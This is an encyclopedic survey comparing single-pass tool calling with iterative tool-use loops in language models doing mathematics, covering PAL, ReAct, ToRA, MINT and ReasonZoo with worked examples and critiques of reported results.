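# Iterative Tool Use Compared with Single-Pass Tool Calling in Language Models

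## Calling a tool once and calling it in a loop

In research on large language models, tool use means that a model passes part of its work to an outside program and continues from the result. The tool may be a search engine or a calculator; for mathematics it is usually a Python interpreter, which runs code the model writes. In *single-pass tool calling*, the model writes its program once, and the answer comes from that one output. In a *tool-use loop*, the model repeatedly reasons, calls the tool and reads the output until it gives an answer or reaches a limit.

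A loop is more flexible than a single call but takes more compute, because every round adds text for the model to process. It is hard to establish whether a loop solves more problems than one well-written program, since moving from a single pass to a loop changes several things at once.

### Why mathematics needs a tool

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it does arithmetic by predicting digits. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why this works badly. Models make arithmetic errors, especially with large numbers; they cannot solve complicated equations; and they are inefficient at writing out repeated steps. One of the paper's examples repeats a calculation 50 times, which a few lines of Python can do exactly. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each addition right, its chance of getting all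 50 right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of large numbers by replacing one number in each question of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, solved 65.6% of the original problems when it reasoned in text, but only 23.1% of the altered ones. When it wrote a program instead, it solved 72.0% of the original problems and 61.2% of the altered ones. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly identical for the small and the large number, so the errors in those cases came from the arithmetic rather than the plan.

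An interpreter corrects calculation errors and little else. In *Evaluating and Improving Tool-Augmented Computation-Intensive Math Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had four models of the time solve Chinese middle-school algebra problems in text. Between 70% and 79% of the wrong solutions had their first mistake in the first step, and some of those mistakes were misapplied mathematics, which exact arithmetic does not correct.

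Models can use code for more than arithmetic. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) separates a calculator pattern, where the model reasons in writing and uses code only for arithmetic or checking, from an algorithmic pattern, where it turns the whole problem into a program. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) adds exploration, where the model tries cases in the interpreter when the route to a solution is not obvious. Exploration has the clearest need for a loop, because trying cases helps only if the model can read the results and act on them.

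### How a call works

To call a tool, the model writes code as ordinary text between markers established by its prompt or training. The surrounding software (the *harness*) detects the block, stops generation and sends the code to the interpreter. It then appends the printed output or error message to the text so far, and the model resumes writing. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) puts the words "Code Execution Results:" in front of the output. The calculator in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) returns a short observation such as "= 44". The model receives only the returned text, so it doesn't get any result that the code computes but doesn't print.

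Single-pass calling then looks like this:

1. Give the model the problem.
2. The model writes a program.
3. The interpreter runs the program once.
4. The harness takes the output as the answer, or the model turns the output into an answer.

And the loop:

1. Give the model the problem and set a limit on the number of turns.
2. The model writes some reasoning, followed by either a call or a final answer.
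3. If it has written a final answer, stop.
4. If it has written a call, run the code and append the output or the error message to the text.
5. If turns remain, return to step 2. Otherwise stop without an answer.

One round of reasoning, call and returned output is a *turn*, and the full record of one attempt at a problem is a *trajectory*. The reasoning a model writes immediately before a call is *pre-call reasoning*. *Reflection* is text in which the model assesses an earlier step, call or output before choosing its next step. Some systems also have a *planner*, either a separate model or a trained behaviour of the same model, that decides which calls to make and when. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *ChatCoT* that a system that plans every call in advance cannot respond to the tool afterwards, even when there is an obvious mistake. They add that stopping for each call interrupts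 the reasoning.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of conversations with language models, treats a single turn as the one-step case of a longer trajectory. Similarly, a tool loop limited to one call is close to a single pass. The survey considers an exchange interactive when the model's earlier moves affect what it reads later, and this test is useful for tool calls too.

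### Program-aided prompting and ReAct

Single-pass calling for mathematics goes back to two papers from November 2022, *Program of Thoughts Prompting* and *PAL*. Both showed Codex a few worked examples and had it answer new questions by writing programs. On GSM8K, program-of-thoughts prompting solved 71.6% of problems, against 63.1% for reasoning in text. Using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in the text reasoning raised its score only to 65.4%, so most of the gain came from writing the solution as a program. In *PAL*, Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished it. They noted that one could instead run it piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, but left that out for simplicity.

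The loop had appeared a month earlier, outside mathematics, in *ReAct* (2022). Yao, Zhao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, to write a thought, take an action such as a Wikipedia search, read the resulting observation, and repeat. They tested the loop on multi-step questions, fact checking, a text game and a simulated shopping site, and also ran a version that kept the actions but removed the thoughts. The full loop scored slightly higher than the version without thoughts, with 27.4% against 25.7% on the multi-step questions of HotpotQA and 60.9% against 58.9% on the fact-checking set FEVER. On HotpotQA, plain reasoning with no tool did slightly better than the loop, at 29.4%. The loop also had its own failure, in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

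*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes where ReAct's gains came from. In its experiments on sequential tasks, such as those in the text game AlfWorld, performance depended on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on interleaving thoughts with actions. This criticism of prompting does not directly apply to later systems that learn the loop through training, because they depend less on examples in the prompt.

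### The same problem both ways

The Fibonacci numbers start with 0 and 1, and each later one is the sum of the two before it. If the starting 0 has index 0, what remainder does the Fibonacci number with index 10^18 + 3 leave when divided by 7?

Suppose the model's first program adds the terms one by one and keeps only the remainders. At ten million additions a second, it would take about 3,000 years, so the interpreter stops it. Under single-pass calling, the model can't try another program, and the only output is a timeout message, which doesn't provide the answer.

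In a loop the model reads the timeout and can write some more reasoning. Each remainder depends only on the two before it, and there are just 49 possible pairs of remainders, so the sequence has to repeat soon. A second program prints the first forty remainders:

0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 1, 6, 0, 6, 6, 5, 4, 2, 6, 1, 0, 1, ...

The pair 0, 1 recurs at index 16, so the period is 16. Since 10^18 is a multiple of 16, the remainder at index 10^18 + 3 is the same as at index 3, which is 2. Finding this answer took two calls.

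A better first program would have got there in one pass. Two identities, known as fast doubling, jump from index k to index 2k:

F(2k) = F(k) × (2F(k+1) − F(k))

F(2k+1) = F(k)² + F(k+1)²

The number 10^18 has 60 binary digits, so a program that applies these identities and reduces to remainders at each step needs only about sixty steps and finishes almost immediately. The example shows that a loop can help a model recover from a poor first program, but not that the problem requires a loop. A single-pass model can also reason before its call, and if it considered the size of 10^18 before writing any code, it might choose fast doubling. A good model could even find the period by hand and skip the tool.

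### What a loop adds

In the example, the loop let the model see the output, call the tool again, and write out reasoning between calls. A loop may also keep variables in the interpreter's memory, so that each call can use what earlier calls computed. The Fibonacci solution did not need this, though a third call could have looked up the answer in the list that the second call built.

Systems differ in whether the model sees a tool's output, can call again, and writes out its reasoning between calls. For one set of multiple-choice questions, Chen, Ma and colleagues fed the program's output back to the model, which used it to finish the answer in text but could not call again. In their example, the program computes that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model has to turn this into a time of day. The version of ReAct without thoughts could call again but wrote no reasoning between calls.

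A model that calls an interpreter in a loop may do much better if its variables persist between turns. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared a *persistent* interpreter, which keeps variables from turn to turn, with a *stateless* one, which starts each turn afresh. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on examples from a persistent interpreter, then tested it on both. The task was to inspect items with hidden properties and pick the most valuable selection under a weight limit. With up to 80 tool calls per turn, the model reached 0.77 of the best possible value on the persistent interpreter. On the stateless one it reached 0.61 and used 4.4 times as much text, most of it to rebuild lost records. With up to 25 calls per turn, it scored 0.66 on the persistent interpreter and 0.07 on the stateless one. The test used 25 problems,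 and the instructions to the model changed along with the interpreter, so the interpreter alone may not explain the gap.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) counted 1,213 errors in a data-analysis system with a stateless interpreter and 91 with a persistent one. The errors with the stateless interpreter came mainly from undefined variables and conflicting definitions. Many mathematical systems still do without persistence. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reproduces the prompt of ReTool, a 2025 training method, which instructs the model to write complete scripts with all their imports. Such scripts suit an interpreter that keeps no state between calls.

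A fair comparison of a loop with a single pass therefore has to name which of the four it varies. It should also hold other things steady, including the limit on turns and the amount of computation. Turn limits differ tenfold between two recent studies of mathematical tool use. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 5 rounds, and *PruneTIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) allowed 50. Computation matters because extra single passes can also raise scores. When Gao and colleagues ran their single-pass method 40 times on each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer, its score rose from 72.0% to 80.4%. A loop that writes several times as much text as a single pass should have to beat several single passes, but experimenters do not always make that comparison.

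Offering a model a tool can also lower its accuracy, even when the model hardly uses it. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Python to Qwen3 *thinking* models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. On the hard competition problems of BeyondAIME, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, although it made almost no calls. The non-thinking version of the same model made 1.38 calls per attempt, and its accuracy fell further, from 51.3% to 39.5%, even though Cheng and colleagues present this fragility as a trait of thinking models.

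In one of their cases, a 30-billion-parameter model could call a tool repeatedly but called it only once. Its written derivation for a counting problem gave 2420/32, or 75.625, which cannot be right because a count must be a whole number. The model then made its one call at the end, copying its flawed assumptions into the code. The code used whole-number division, which hid the error by dropping the fraction, and the model answered 75. After training, a version that ran code throughout the derivation found the correct answer, 88.

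### Faulty calls

Calls go wrong in several ways, and the Fibonacci problem can illustrate all of them.

| Fault | Meaning | In the Fibonacci problem |
|---|---|---|
| Premature call | The model issues the call before it has done the reasoning needed to make it useful | Running the term-by-term program without considering the size of 10^18 |
| Premature execution | The harness runs code before the model needs the result, and the output interrupts the reasoning | The model only defines a fast-doubling function; the harness runs the definition and returns nothing |
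| Unnecessary call | The model answers the question reliably without the tool | Using Python to divide 10 by 7 |
| Irrelevant call | The tool cannot help with the question | Sending the question to a currency converter |
| Erroneous call | The call returns an error message | The timeout, or a misspelt variable name |
| Early answer | The model commits itself before it has the evidence | Guessing a remainder straight after the timeout |

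The categories overlap. The term-by-term program is a premature call, and once it times out it is an erroneous one too.

Erroneous calls are the easiest to count, because Zhang, Song and colleagues need only check whether the tool returned an error message. But this check misses code that runs without an error and prints a wrong number, so it would have missed the call that produced 75. Counting unnecessary calls requires knowing what the model can do without the tool. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), who call such calls redundant, measured this by running a model up to 1,024 times on the same problem with no tool.

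Premature execution is partly a fault of the harness. Wang and colleagues describe systems that run any code block as soon as they detect it, even when the model is only defining a function. The output comes back empty, and in some attempts the model invents a result and stops. They used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to count these cases and checked a random tenth of its labels by hand. In case studies, Zhang, Song and colleagues found that a model may also answer too early because it stops checking its work after a run of failed calls. Premature calls are the hardest to count because someone has to judge what reasoning was missing.

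### Training methods, scores and test sets

Models learn to call tools mainly through two kinds of training. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate worked solutions that include tool calls, by adjusting its weights to make those texts more probable. *Reinforcement learning* has the model produce its own attempts, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics the score is often an *outcome-only reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Wang and colleagues, for example, give 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This kind of training commonly excludes the tool's output from the learning step, as *Learning to Use Tools* does, because the model did not write it.

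The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same problem with one another. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, this saves memory, and it usually goes with many more attempts per problem. Each attempt receives an *advantage*:

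advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If three of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a cap on how much any one update can gain. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the reward depends only on the outcome, everything the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless tool call in a correct attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

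Papers in this literature often report *pass@1*, the chance that one attempt is correct, and *avg@k*, which estimates pass@1 by averaging over k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 6 of 8 attempts has an avg@8 of 75% on that problem. For larger k, pass@k usually means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it is generally higher than pass@1.

The test sets differ in difficulty. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems in basic arithmetic reasoning. MATH has competition problems in seven categories, including algebra, geometry and number theory, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing; many papers use a subset of 500. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a qualifying round for the United States olympiad. There are two exams a year with 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With only 30 problems a year, a single problem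 changes a score by 3.3 percentage points, which is why Zhang, Song and colleagues average over 32 runs. Averaging reduces the random variation between runs, but the result still depends on the same 30 problems.

Strong models solve nearly every problem in some of these sets. GPT-4 scored 97.2% on GSM8K by writing programs in tests by Chen, Ma and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues report 99.2% on AIME 2025 for their trained 30-billion-parameter model. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) argues that the usual mathematical sets contain many problems that models solve without any tool, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most sets may require a tool only once. Problems that need one call or none cannot show how much calling a tool in a loop helps.

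## ToRA: reasoning written between pieces of code

Program-of-thoughts prompting takes its answer from a single program, while the ReAct experiments alternated thoughts and actions on tasks outside mathematics. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) combined these ideas in *ToRA*. They trained open models to write some reasoning, write a program, read its output and continue in text, with the option of writing another program. They called this format *tool-integrated reasoning*.

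ToRA's 34-billion-parameter model solved 50.8% of the problems in MATH and was the first open model to pass 50%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 44.6%, about twice the 22.7% of WizardMath-70B, the best open model before it. These scores are now dated, as Cheng and colleagues' trained model has solved nearly every problem in AIME 2025, a much harder set.

Later work kept the format but changed the training. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) treat each round as one step of a decision process. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is reasoning with its code, and the interpreter returns an observation. They first fine-tuned Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on such trajectories, then trained it to prefer whole trajectories with a correct final answer over those with a wrong one.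 Its score on MATH rose from 46.1% to 51.2%. *THOR* applies reinforcement learning to the same format and trains on the code of individual steps as well as on the final answer.

### An attempt in ToRA's notation

Gou and colleagues write a trajectory as a string of three repeating parts:

τ = r₁ a₁ o₁ r₂ a₂ o₂ … rₙ

Here r is a *rationale* (a passage of reasoning), a is a program and o is the program's output. A boxed final answer in a rationale ends the attempt. Otherwise the harness adds round i to the trajectory, with ⊕ meaning that one text follows another:

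τᵢ = τᵢ₋₁ ⊕ rᵢ ⊕ aᵢ ⊕ oᵢ

The limit was three rounds. One of the paper's examples uses two rounds on the problem of finding the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133.

- r₁ rewrites the squares as (a + b)² and (a − b)², and a₁ passes the resulting equation to a symbolic solver.
- o₁ is an expression that still contains a, so it isn't an answer.
- r₂ notes that the solution was incorrect and starts again from x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y). Since 133 is 1 × 133 or 7 × 19, the pair (x, y) is (67, 66) or (13, 6).
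- a₂ adds 13² and 6², and o₂ is 205.
- r₃ gives 205 as the answer.

The model learned from the first program's output that its approach had failed, and a single-pass system could not have used that information. But the mathematics that corrected the attempt is all in r₂, the reasoning written between the two programs, and the second program only adds 169 and 36.

### What the models imitated

No existing data set had solutions in this format, so Gou and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write them for the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. They first took GPT-4's most probable solution to each question. Where that was wrong, they sampled ten more and kept up to four correct ones. This gave at least one correct solution for 98.2% of the GSM8K questions and 83.1% of the MATH questions. Coverage fell with difficulty, from 97.7% of MATH questions at the easiest level to 68.0% at the hardest.

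They also tried giving GPT-4 the human-written solutions as hints. GPT-4 tended to copy the hints and ignore the tool's output, especially when the two disagreed, so they dropped the idea.

The finished corpus has about 16,000 trajectories. Gou and colleagues removed every one in which a program had returned an error, because they did not want the models to learn faulty intermediate steps. The side effect is that the corpus contains no example of a model reading an error message and repairing its code. ToRA models then learned by imitation, with a loss that covers only the rationales and programs:

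loss = − Σ log P(next rationale and program | question and everything before them)

GPT-4 had usually supplied one solution per question, and Gou and colleagues worried that this would make the models rigid. Their method, *output space shaping*, added more solutions in two ways. First, they drew 64 attempts at each training question from models that had finished imitation learning, and kept those with a correct answer and no tool errors. Second, they reused the wrong attempts, most of which had usable opening lines because they went wrong only partway through. They cut each wrong attempt at successive line breaks and had a teacher model, a 34-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA trained on the same corpus, write the rest from each cut.

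This produced 233,000 distinct valid samples and 69,000 corrected ones. ToRA added up to four of these per question to its training set. Shaping raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on MATH. Most of the gain came from the extra valid samples, and the teacher's corrections added only about one point.

### Three formats compared

Gou and colleagues isolated the effect of format by training Meta's LLaMA-2 models on reasoning only, programs only, or the two interleaved. They used the same amount of MATH data for each format and no output space shaping. They also compared the formats on GPT-4 through prompting alone. The scores are percentages of MATH problems solved.

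| Model | Reasoning only | Program only | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7.2 | 27.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 9.2 | 31.3 | 37.5 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 14.9 | 39.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4 | 42.5 | 51.8 | 61.6 |

With LLaMA-2, the interleaved format beat program-only by 6.7 points on average and reasoning-only by 29.0. With GPT-4, it beat program-only by 9.8 points and reasoning-only by 19.1.

I would put less weight on the second pair of numbers.

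The reasoning-only scores for LLaMA-2 are identical to those the paper reports for models fine-tuned on the human-written solutions in GSM8K and MATH, so the reasoning-only models were probably not trained on GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4's 42.5% comes from an earlier paper by other researchers. The comparison with program-only is less confounded.

Gou and colleagues also removed the rationale from ToRA-Code, the version built on CodeLLaMA, and broke the scores down by topic. They report losses of 7.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.9 for the 13-billion one, measured against the model with output space shaping. If the program-only version was trained without shaping, as in the LLaMA-2 comparison, it should be compared with the unshaped model, and the losses shrink to 3.4 and 4.4 points. The table gives both baselines for the 13-billion-parameter model.

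| MATH topic | Program only | Interleaved, no shaping | Interleaved, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precalculus | 15.8 | 26.0 | 31.1 |
| Geometry | 16.3 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| Intermediate algebra | 27.1 | 32.8 | 35.7 |
| Algebra | 56.5 | 61.2 | 66.7 |
| Number theory | 50.4 | 52.6 | 55.6 |
| Counting and probability | 36.9 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| Prealgebra | 55.3 | 55.6 | 58.7 |
| All topics | 40.2 | 44.6 | 48.1 |

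Precalculus gains the most from the rationale, 10 points over one baseline and 15 over the other. Prealgebra gains almost nothing over the unshaped model. Number theory also gains little, perhaps because a short program can often check every case.

One of the worked examples in the GPT-4 prompt suggests why precalculus differs. The task is to convert a point to spherical coordinates, with the angle θ between 0 and 2π. The program returns θ = −π/2, which is the right direction but outside that range, and a program-only system would have submitted it. The closing rationale adds 2π to get 3π/2.

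### About one call per problem

The trained ToRA models were allowed three tool rounds per problem but averaged 1.02. If every problem took at least one call, at most one in fifty took a second. Even if every second call had corrected a wrong answer, that would explain only about two points of the 6.7-point gain in accuracy over program-only. The average may include easy word problems as well as MATH, so second calls could have been more common on the hard questions. Still, most of the gain must have come from planning before a single call and interpreting its output afterward. ToRA is therefore good evidence for the interleaved format but weak evidence for repeated revision.

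The models sometimes stopped when another round would have helped. One problem asks for the infinite sum of (k + 2) / (k! + (k + 1)! + (k + 2)!) from k = 1. The program returned the sum unevaluated. The model had two rounds left, but it wrote that the sum had no simple expression and boxed the unevaluated sum as its answer. The sum is 1/2, because each term equals 1/(k + 1)! − 1/(k + 2)! and all but the first part of the first term cancels. The paper nevertheless lists this example among its successes.

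*SBSC* (2025) compares a ToRA-style prompt and PAL with a method that uses more rounds, in which the model solves an olympiad problem step by step and writes a program for each step. In one set of runs, PAL solved 24.6% of AIME problems, the ToRA-style prompt 22.4% and step-by-step coding 30.7%. Across four test sets, the ToRA-style prompt and PAL stayed within four points of each other, while step-by-step coding beat the better of the two by five to seven points. On these harder problems, interleaving reasoning with code added little by itself over writing a single program, while working through several programs added more. The step-by-step method also does more computation per attempt, which may account for part of its lead.

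### How ToRA's attempts failed

Gou and colleagues labelled 100 failed trajectories by hand. Reasoning errors made up 38% of them, inappropriate tool use 10%, syntax errors 9% and runtime errors 9%. The rest included misread diagrams and invented numbers.

Only the syntax and runtime errors, 18% together, come with an error message. With the others, the model usually gets no outside sign that anything is wrong. In one reasoning error, the question was the smallest multiple of 13 above 500. The program returned 513 (500 + 13), which is not a multiple of 13, and the model reported it as its answer. The correct answer is 507.

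In one example of inappropriate tool use, the task was to find the largest value of an expression in three complex numbers of fixed magnitude. The model called a function that picks the largest item in a list, which cannot maximise over unknowns, so it returned the same formula unsolved. The model then answered 25 without making another call. The correct answer is 87.

Error messages did not guarantee a repair either. In one of the syntax-error cases, the model had to add up the whole numbers for which a curve lies above a line. Its first program failed because of a faulty comparison. The model then wrongly decided that the curve was a parabola and narrowed the range of numbers. It kept the same comparison, and the second program also failed.

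### MINT: changing the number of turns

ToRA's experiments never varied the number of rounds, but *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did, testing 20 models on 586 tasks from eight existing data sets. It ran each model afresh at each limit k, from one to five turns. In a turn, a model could either run Python code or propose an answer. It had two chances to answer, and after a wrong first answer it received the message "Your answer is wrong." The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by five of the models. The second column is the slope of a straight line fitted through each model's scores at the five limits.

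| Model | Fitted gain per turn | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 8.2 | 2.7 | 16.9 | 24.1 | 31.7 | 36.2 |
| claude-instant-1 | 8.0 | 12.1 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 45.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, base | 5.6 | 1.9 | 19.4 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| claude-2 | 3.1 | 26.4 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| CodeLLaMA 7B, base | 1.1 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 |

The paper summarises these slopes as a gain of 1 to 8 points for each additional turn of tool use, which overstates the benefit of repeated calls. At k = 1 a model has to answer without the tool. At k = 2 it can run one program and then answer, which is single-pass calling, or it can answer twice. The gain from repeated calls therefore starts at k = 3. Between k = 2 and k = 5, gpt-3.5-turbo gained 6.4 points per turn, claude-instant-1 4.6, LLaMA-2 70B 2.3 and claude-2 1.5, all below their fitted slopes.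 CodeLLaMA 7B gained almost nothing.

Two features of the design favour longer interactions. First, models are told when an answer is wrong based on the answer key, which a model working alone with an interpreter doesn't have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not penalise repeated guessing. Second, they built the test set by running gpt-3.5-turbo and dropping the problems it finished within two turns. This lowers gpt-3.5-turbo's scores at low turn limits, and it has the steepest slope of all the models.

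MINT is also only partly about mathematics. Of its 586 tasks, 197 come from GSM8K, MATH and TheoremQA, a set of questions that apply theorems. The others involve writing code, answering knowledge questions or moving objects around a simulated house. This mixture affects one of the paper's main findings, that claude-instant-1 starts far behind claude-2 but leads from three turns on. At five turns, claude-2 was still slightly ahead on the reasoning tasks, scoring 52.2% against claude-instant-1's 50.0%, and used fewer turns on average (1.86 against 2.81). Claude-instant-1's overall lead came from the simulated house tasks, where it scored 47.0% against claude-2's 14.2%.

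In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the limit at five turns and had GPT-4 comment on the model's work after each turn, as a helpful user might. This raised success rates by 2 to 17 points. The survey by Li and colleagues combines the two results and reports that each tool use or feedback turn adds 1 to 17 points. But the 17 is the total effect of GPT-4's advice on one small model over a whole interaction, not the effect of an extra tool call. GPT-4 gained nothing from its own comments, solving 69.5% of the tasks without them and 68.8% with them.

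## One program against several turns on the same models

ToRA's program-only and interleaved models were trained separately, each on its own format, and in MINT a program's output never counted as the answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. They ran the same models with no tool, with a single Python program whose output was the answer, and with the option to call Python in a loop. Their test set, ReasonZoo, covers nine kinds of reasoning task, including grade-school mathematics, physics and operations research (scheduling and similar planning problems).

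The table gives average accuracy in percent for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, labeled by parameter count in billions, and for DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model. The last column is the loop's score minus the single program's.

| Model | No tool | One program | Loop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6 | 43.0 | 41.0 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.4 | 49.9 | 47.3 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.8 | 52.8 | 61.0 | +8.2 |
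| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 55.3 | +18.7 |

The single program beat the loop on the two smaller models but lost to it on the two larger ones. The loop beat having no tool on all four, by 3.4 to 15.2 points. The single program raised the Qwen3 models' scores by 5.4 to 7.5 points but lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 5.3. That drop accounts for more than a quarter of the loop's 18.7-point lead over the single program on DeepSeek-R1.

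The gaps on the smaller models may be partly chance. The average gives equal weight to nine categories, which hold between 100 and 607 problems each. Accuracy on 100 problems has a standard error of up to 5 points. If all nine categories were that small and the runs were independent, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of up to 2.4 points. The true figure is lower because some categories are larger, but a deficit of 2.0 or 2.6 points is still weak evidence that a loop hurts small models. The leads of 8.2 and 18.7 points are far too large to explain by chance.

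### What changed besides the number of turns

The two methods also differed in their prompts. The single-program prompt required the model to give a plain answer first and then write code using solver libraries. In the loop, the model could call Python through *function calling*, an interface in which it sends a structured request to the tool and receives the result as a separate message. Because these calls were optional, the model could answer a conceptual question in text, whereas in the single-program condition it had to turn the question into code.

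The loop also let the model correct the format of the output, as ToRA's closing rationales could. ReasonZoo's questions ask for answers in strict formats, such as two numbers inside double square brackets, so a program that prints the right numbers in another format may get no credit. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 did worse with one program than with no tool, though the averages aren't enough to confirm it.

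Function calling may favour models trained more on it, which could explain some of DeepSeek-R1's result. This explanation is less convincing for the Qwen3 models, which come from one family, unless the largest learned the interface much better than the others.

A cleaner experiment would add a fourth condition, in which the model makes one call through the same interface, reads the output and answers in text. Without it, the ReasonZoo averages do not separate the benefit of a second call from the benefit of reading the first result. Reading the first result may help on its own, since ToRA beat its program-only version while averaging 1.02 rounds per problem.

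Two tests from 2026 leave the question open. *TIDE-Bench* compares models with and without tools but has no single-program condition. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, by the seven researchers who built ReasonZoo, also compares attempts with and without tools. Its tool-assisted attempts averaged 1.40 calls, so it again mostly measured the effect of one or two calls.

### Mathematics and physics

One of the paper's mathematical cases shows a gain that a single program could have achieved. The problem starts with the numbers 1 to 100 in a row. Each step erases the first six and writes their sum at the end, until fewer than six numbers remain. The task is to find the sum of the remaining numbers and the last number written.

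The total never changes, so the sum is 5,050. Each step shortens the row by five numbers, so the process takes 19 steps. Without a tool, Qwen3-8B worked through the steps in text, made arithmetic errors and gave the last number as 2,388. In the loop, it wrote a short program that simulated the process and got the correct answer, 2,394. The program never needed revising, so we can learn little from this success about the value of a second call.

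A scheduling problem gives better evidence for repeated calls. The goal is to find the shortest time in which three processors of different speeds can finish a list of tasks. The question mentions ten tasks but lists only seven. Without a tool, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an older Alibaba model for writing code, invented the three missing tasks and answered 4.1 seconds. In the loop, its first program returned 4.09 seconds, and later programs returned 3.01 and finally 2.78, the correct answer. Under the single-program rule, its answer would have been 4.09.

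However, the model presented each of these figures as its final answer and continued until it reached a limit of 16,384 tokens. One program supposedly checked every possible schedule and returned 3.01 seconds, but the schedule it printed takes 4.0 seconds because it gives 8 billion instructions to a processor that handles 2 billion per second. The model treated this result as confirmation of its earlier answer.

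Newer models do not consistently gain from Python on hard mathematics either. In *TIDE-Bench*, GPT-5 moved from 63.8% without tools to 64.6% with them on 500 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Qwen3-8B rose from 32.2% to 33.6%, and Qwen3-32B fell from 34.8% to 32.0%. Changes this small could easily be chance, but GPT-5.4's drop from 68.4% to 60.0% is less likely to be. The paper's explanation is that code helps only after the model has translated the problem into a correct procedure. On the easier sets GSM8K and MATH, tools lowered the average slightly.

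Physics was ReasonZoo's clearest exception. Tools lowered the physics score in all eight comparisons (four models, each with two ways of using Python), although Zhao and colleagues describe models with tools as consistently better than models without them. In one case, Qwen3-32B had to judge four statements about a ball attached to a spring and sliding down a rough vertical rod. Statement B gives the ball's acceleration at a certain point as (3√2 − 4)g, or about 0.24g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

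The true acceleration is √2 g, about 1.41g, so B is false. Without a tool, the model miscalculated it as 2.41g, but this was far enough from B's 0.24g that it still rejected B and answered correctly. In the loop, the tool call only added a distraction, because the problem's difficulty lay in the physics. The model wrote a program that set the acceleration equal to g and printed it, without computing anything from the forces. The output did not match B either, but the model then recognised the program as faulty, cited a "correct calculation" in its place, and accepted B.

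Results on abstract mathematics seem to show the opposite. On Omni-MATH problems that are poorly suited to computation, *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* reports that a tool-using model led a text-only one by about 9% on pass@256. But pass@256 requires only one correct attempt in 256, so a tool can raise it by making new solutions possible, even if it also causes many attempts to fail that would otherwise have been right. Those failures lower the accuracy scores that ReasonZoo reports.

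### Tokens and accuracy

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much text each method needs. Their *performance-aware cost* compares the tokens a model uses with the accuracy it reaches, and a lower figure is better. They also measured the *area under the performance-cost curve*, which plots accuracy against the number of tokens allowed. Suppose two systems each solve half the problems with 16,000 tokens, but with 4,000 tokens one solves 40% and the other 10%. The first has the larger area.

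They conclude that tools make reasoning more efficient on both measures. However, they report one rise in the area, from 32.92 to 33.30, as 0.08, but the difference is 0.38. Their table also lists identical no-tool token counts for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to write exactly the same amount, so one figure is probably a copying error, and any saving calculated from it is unreliable.

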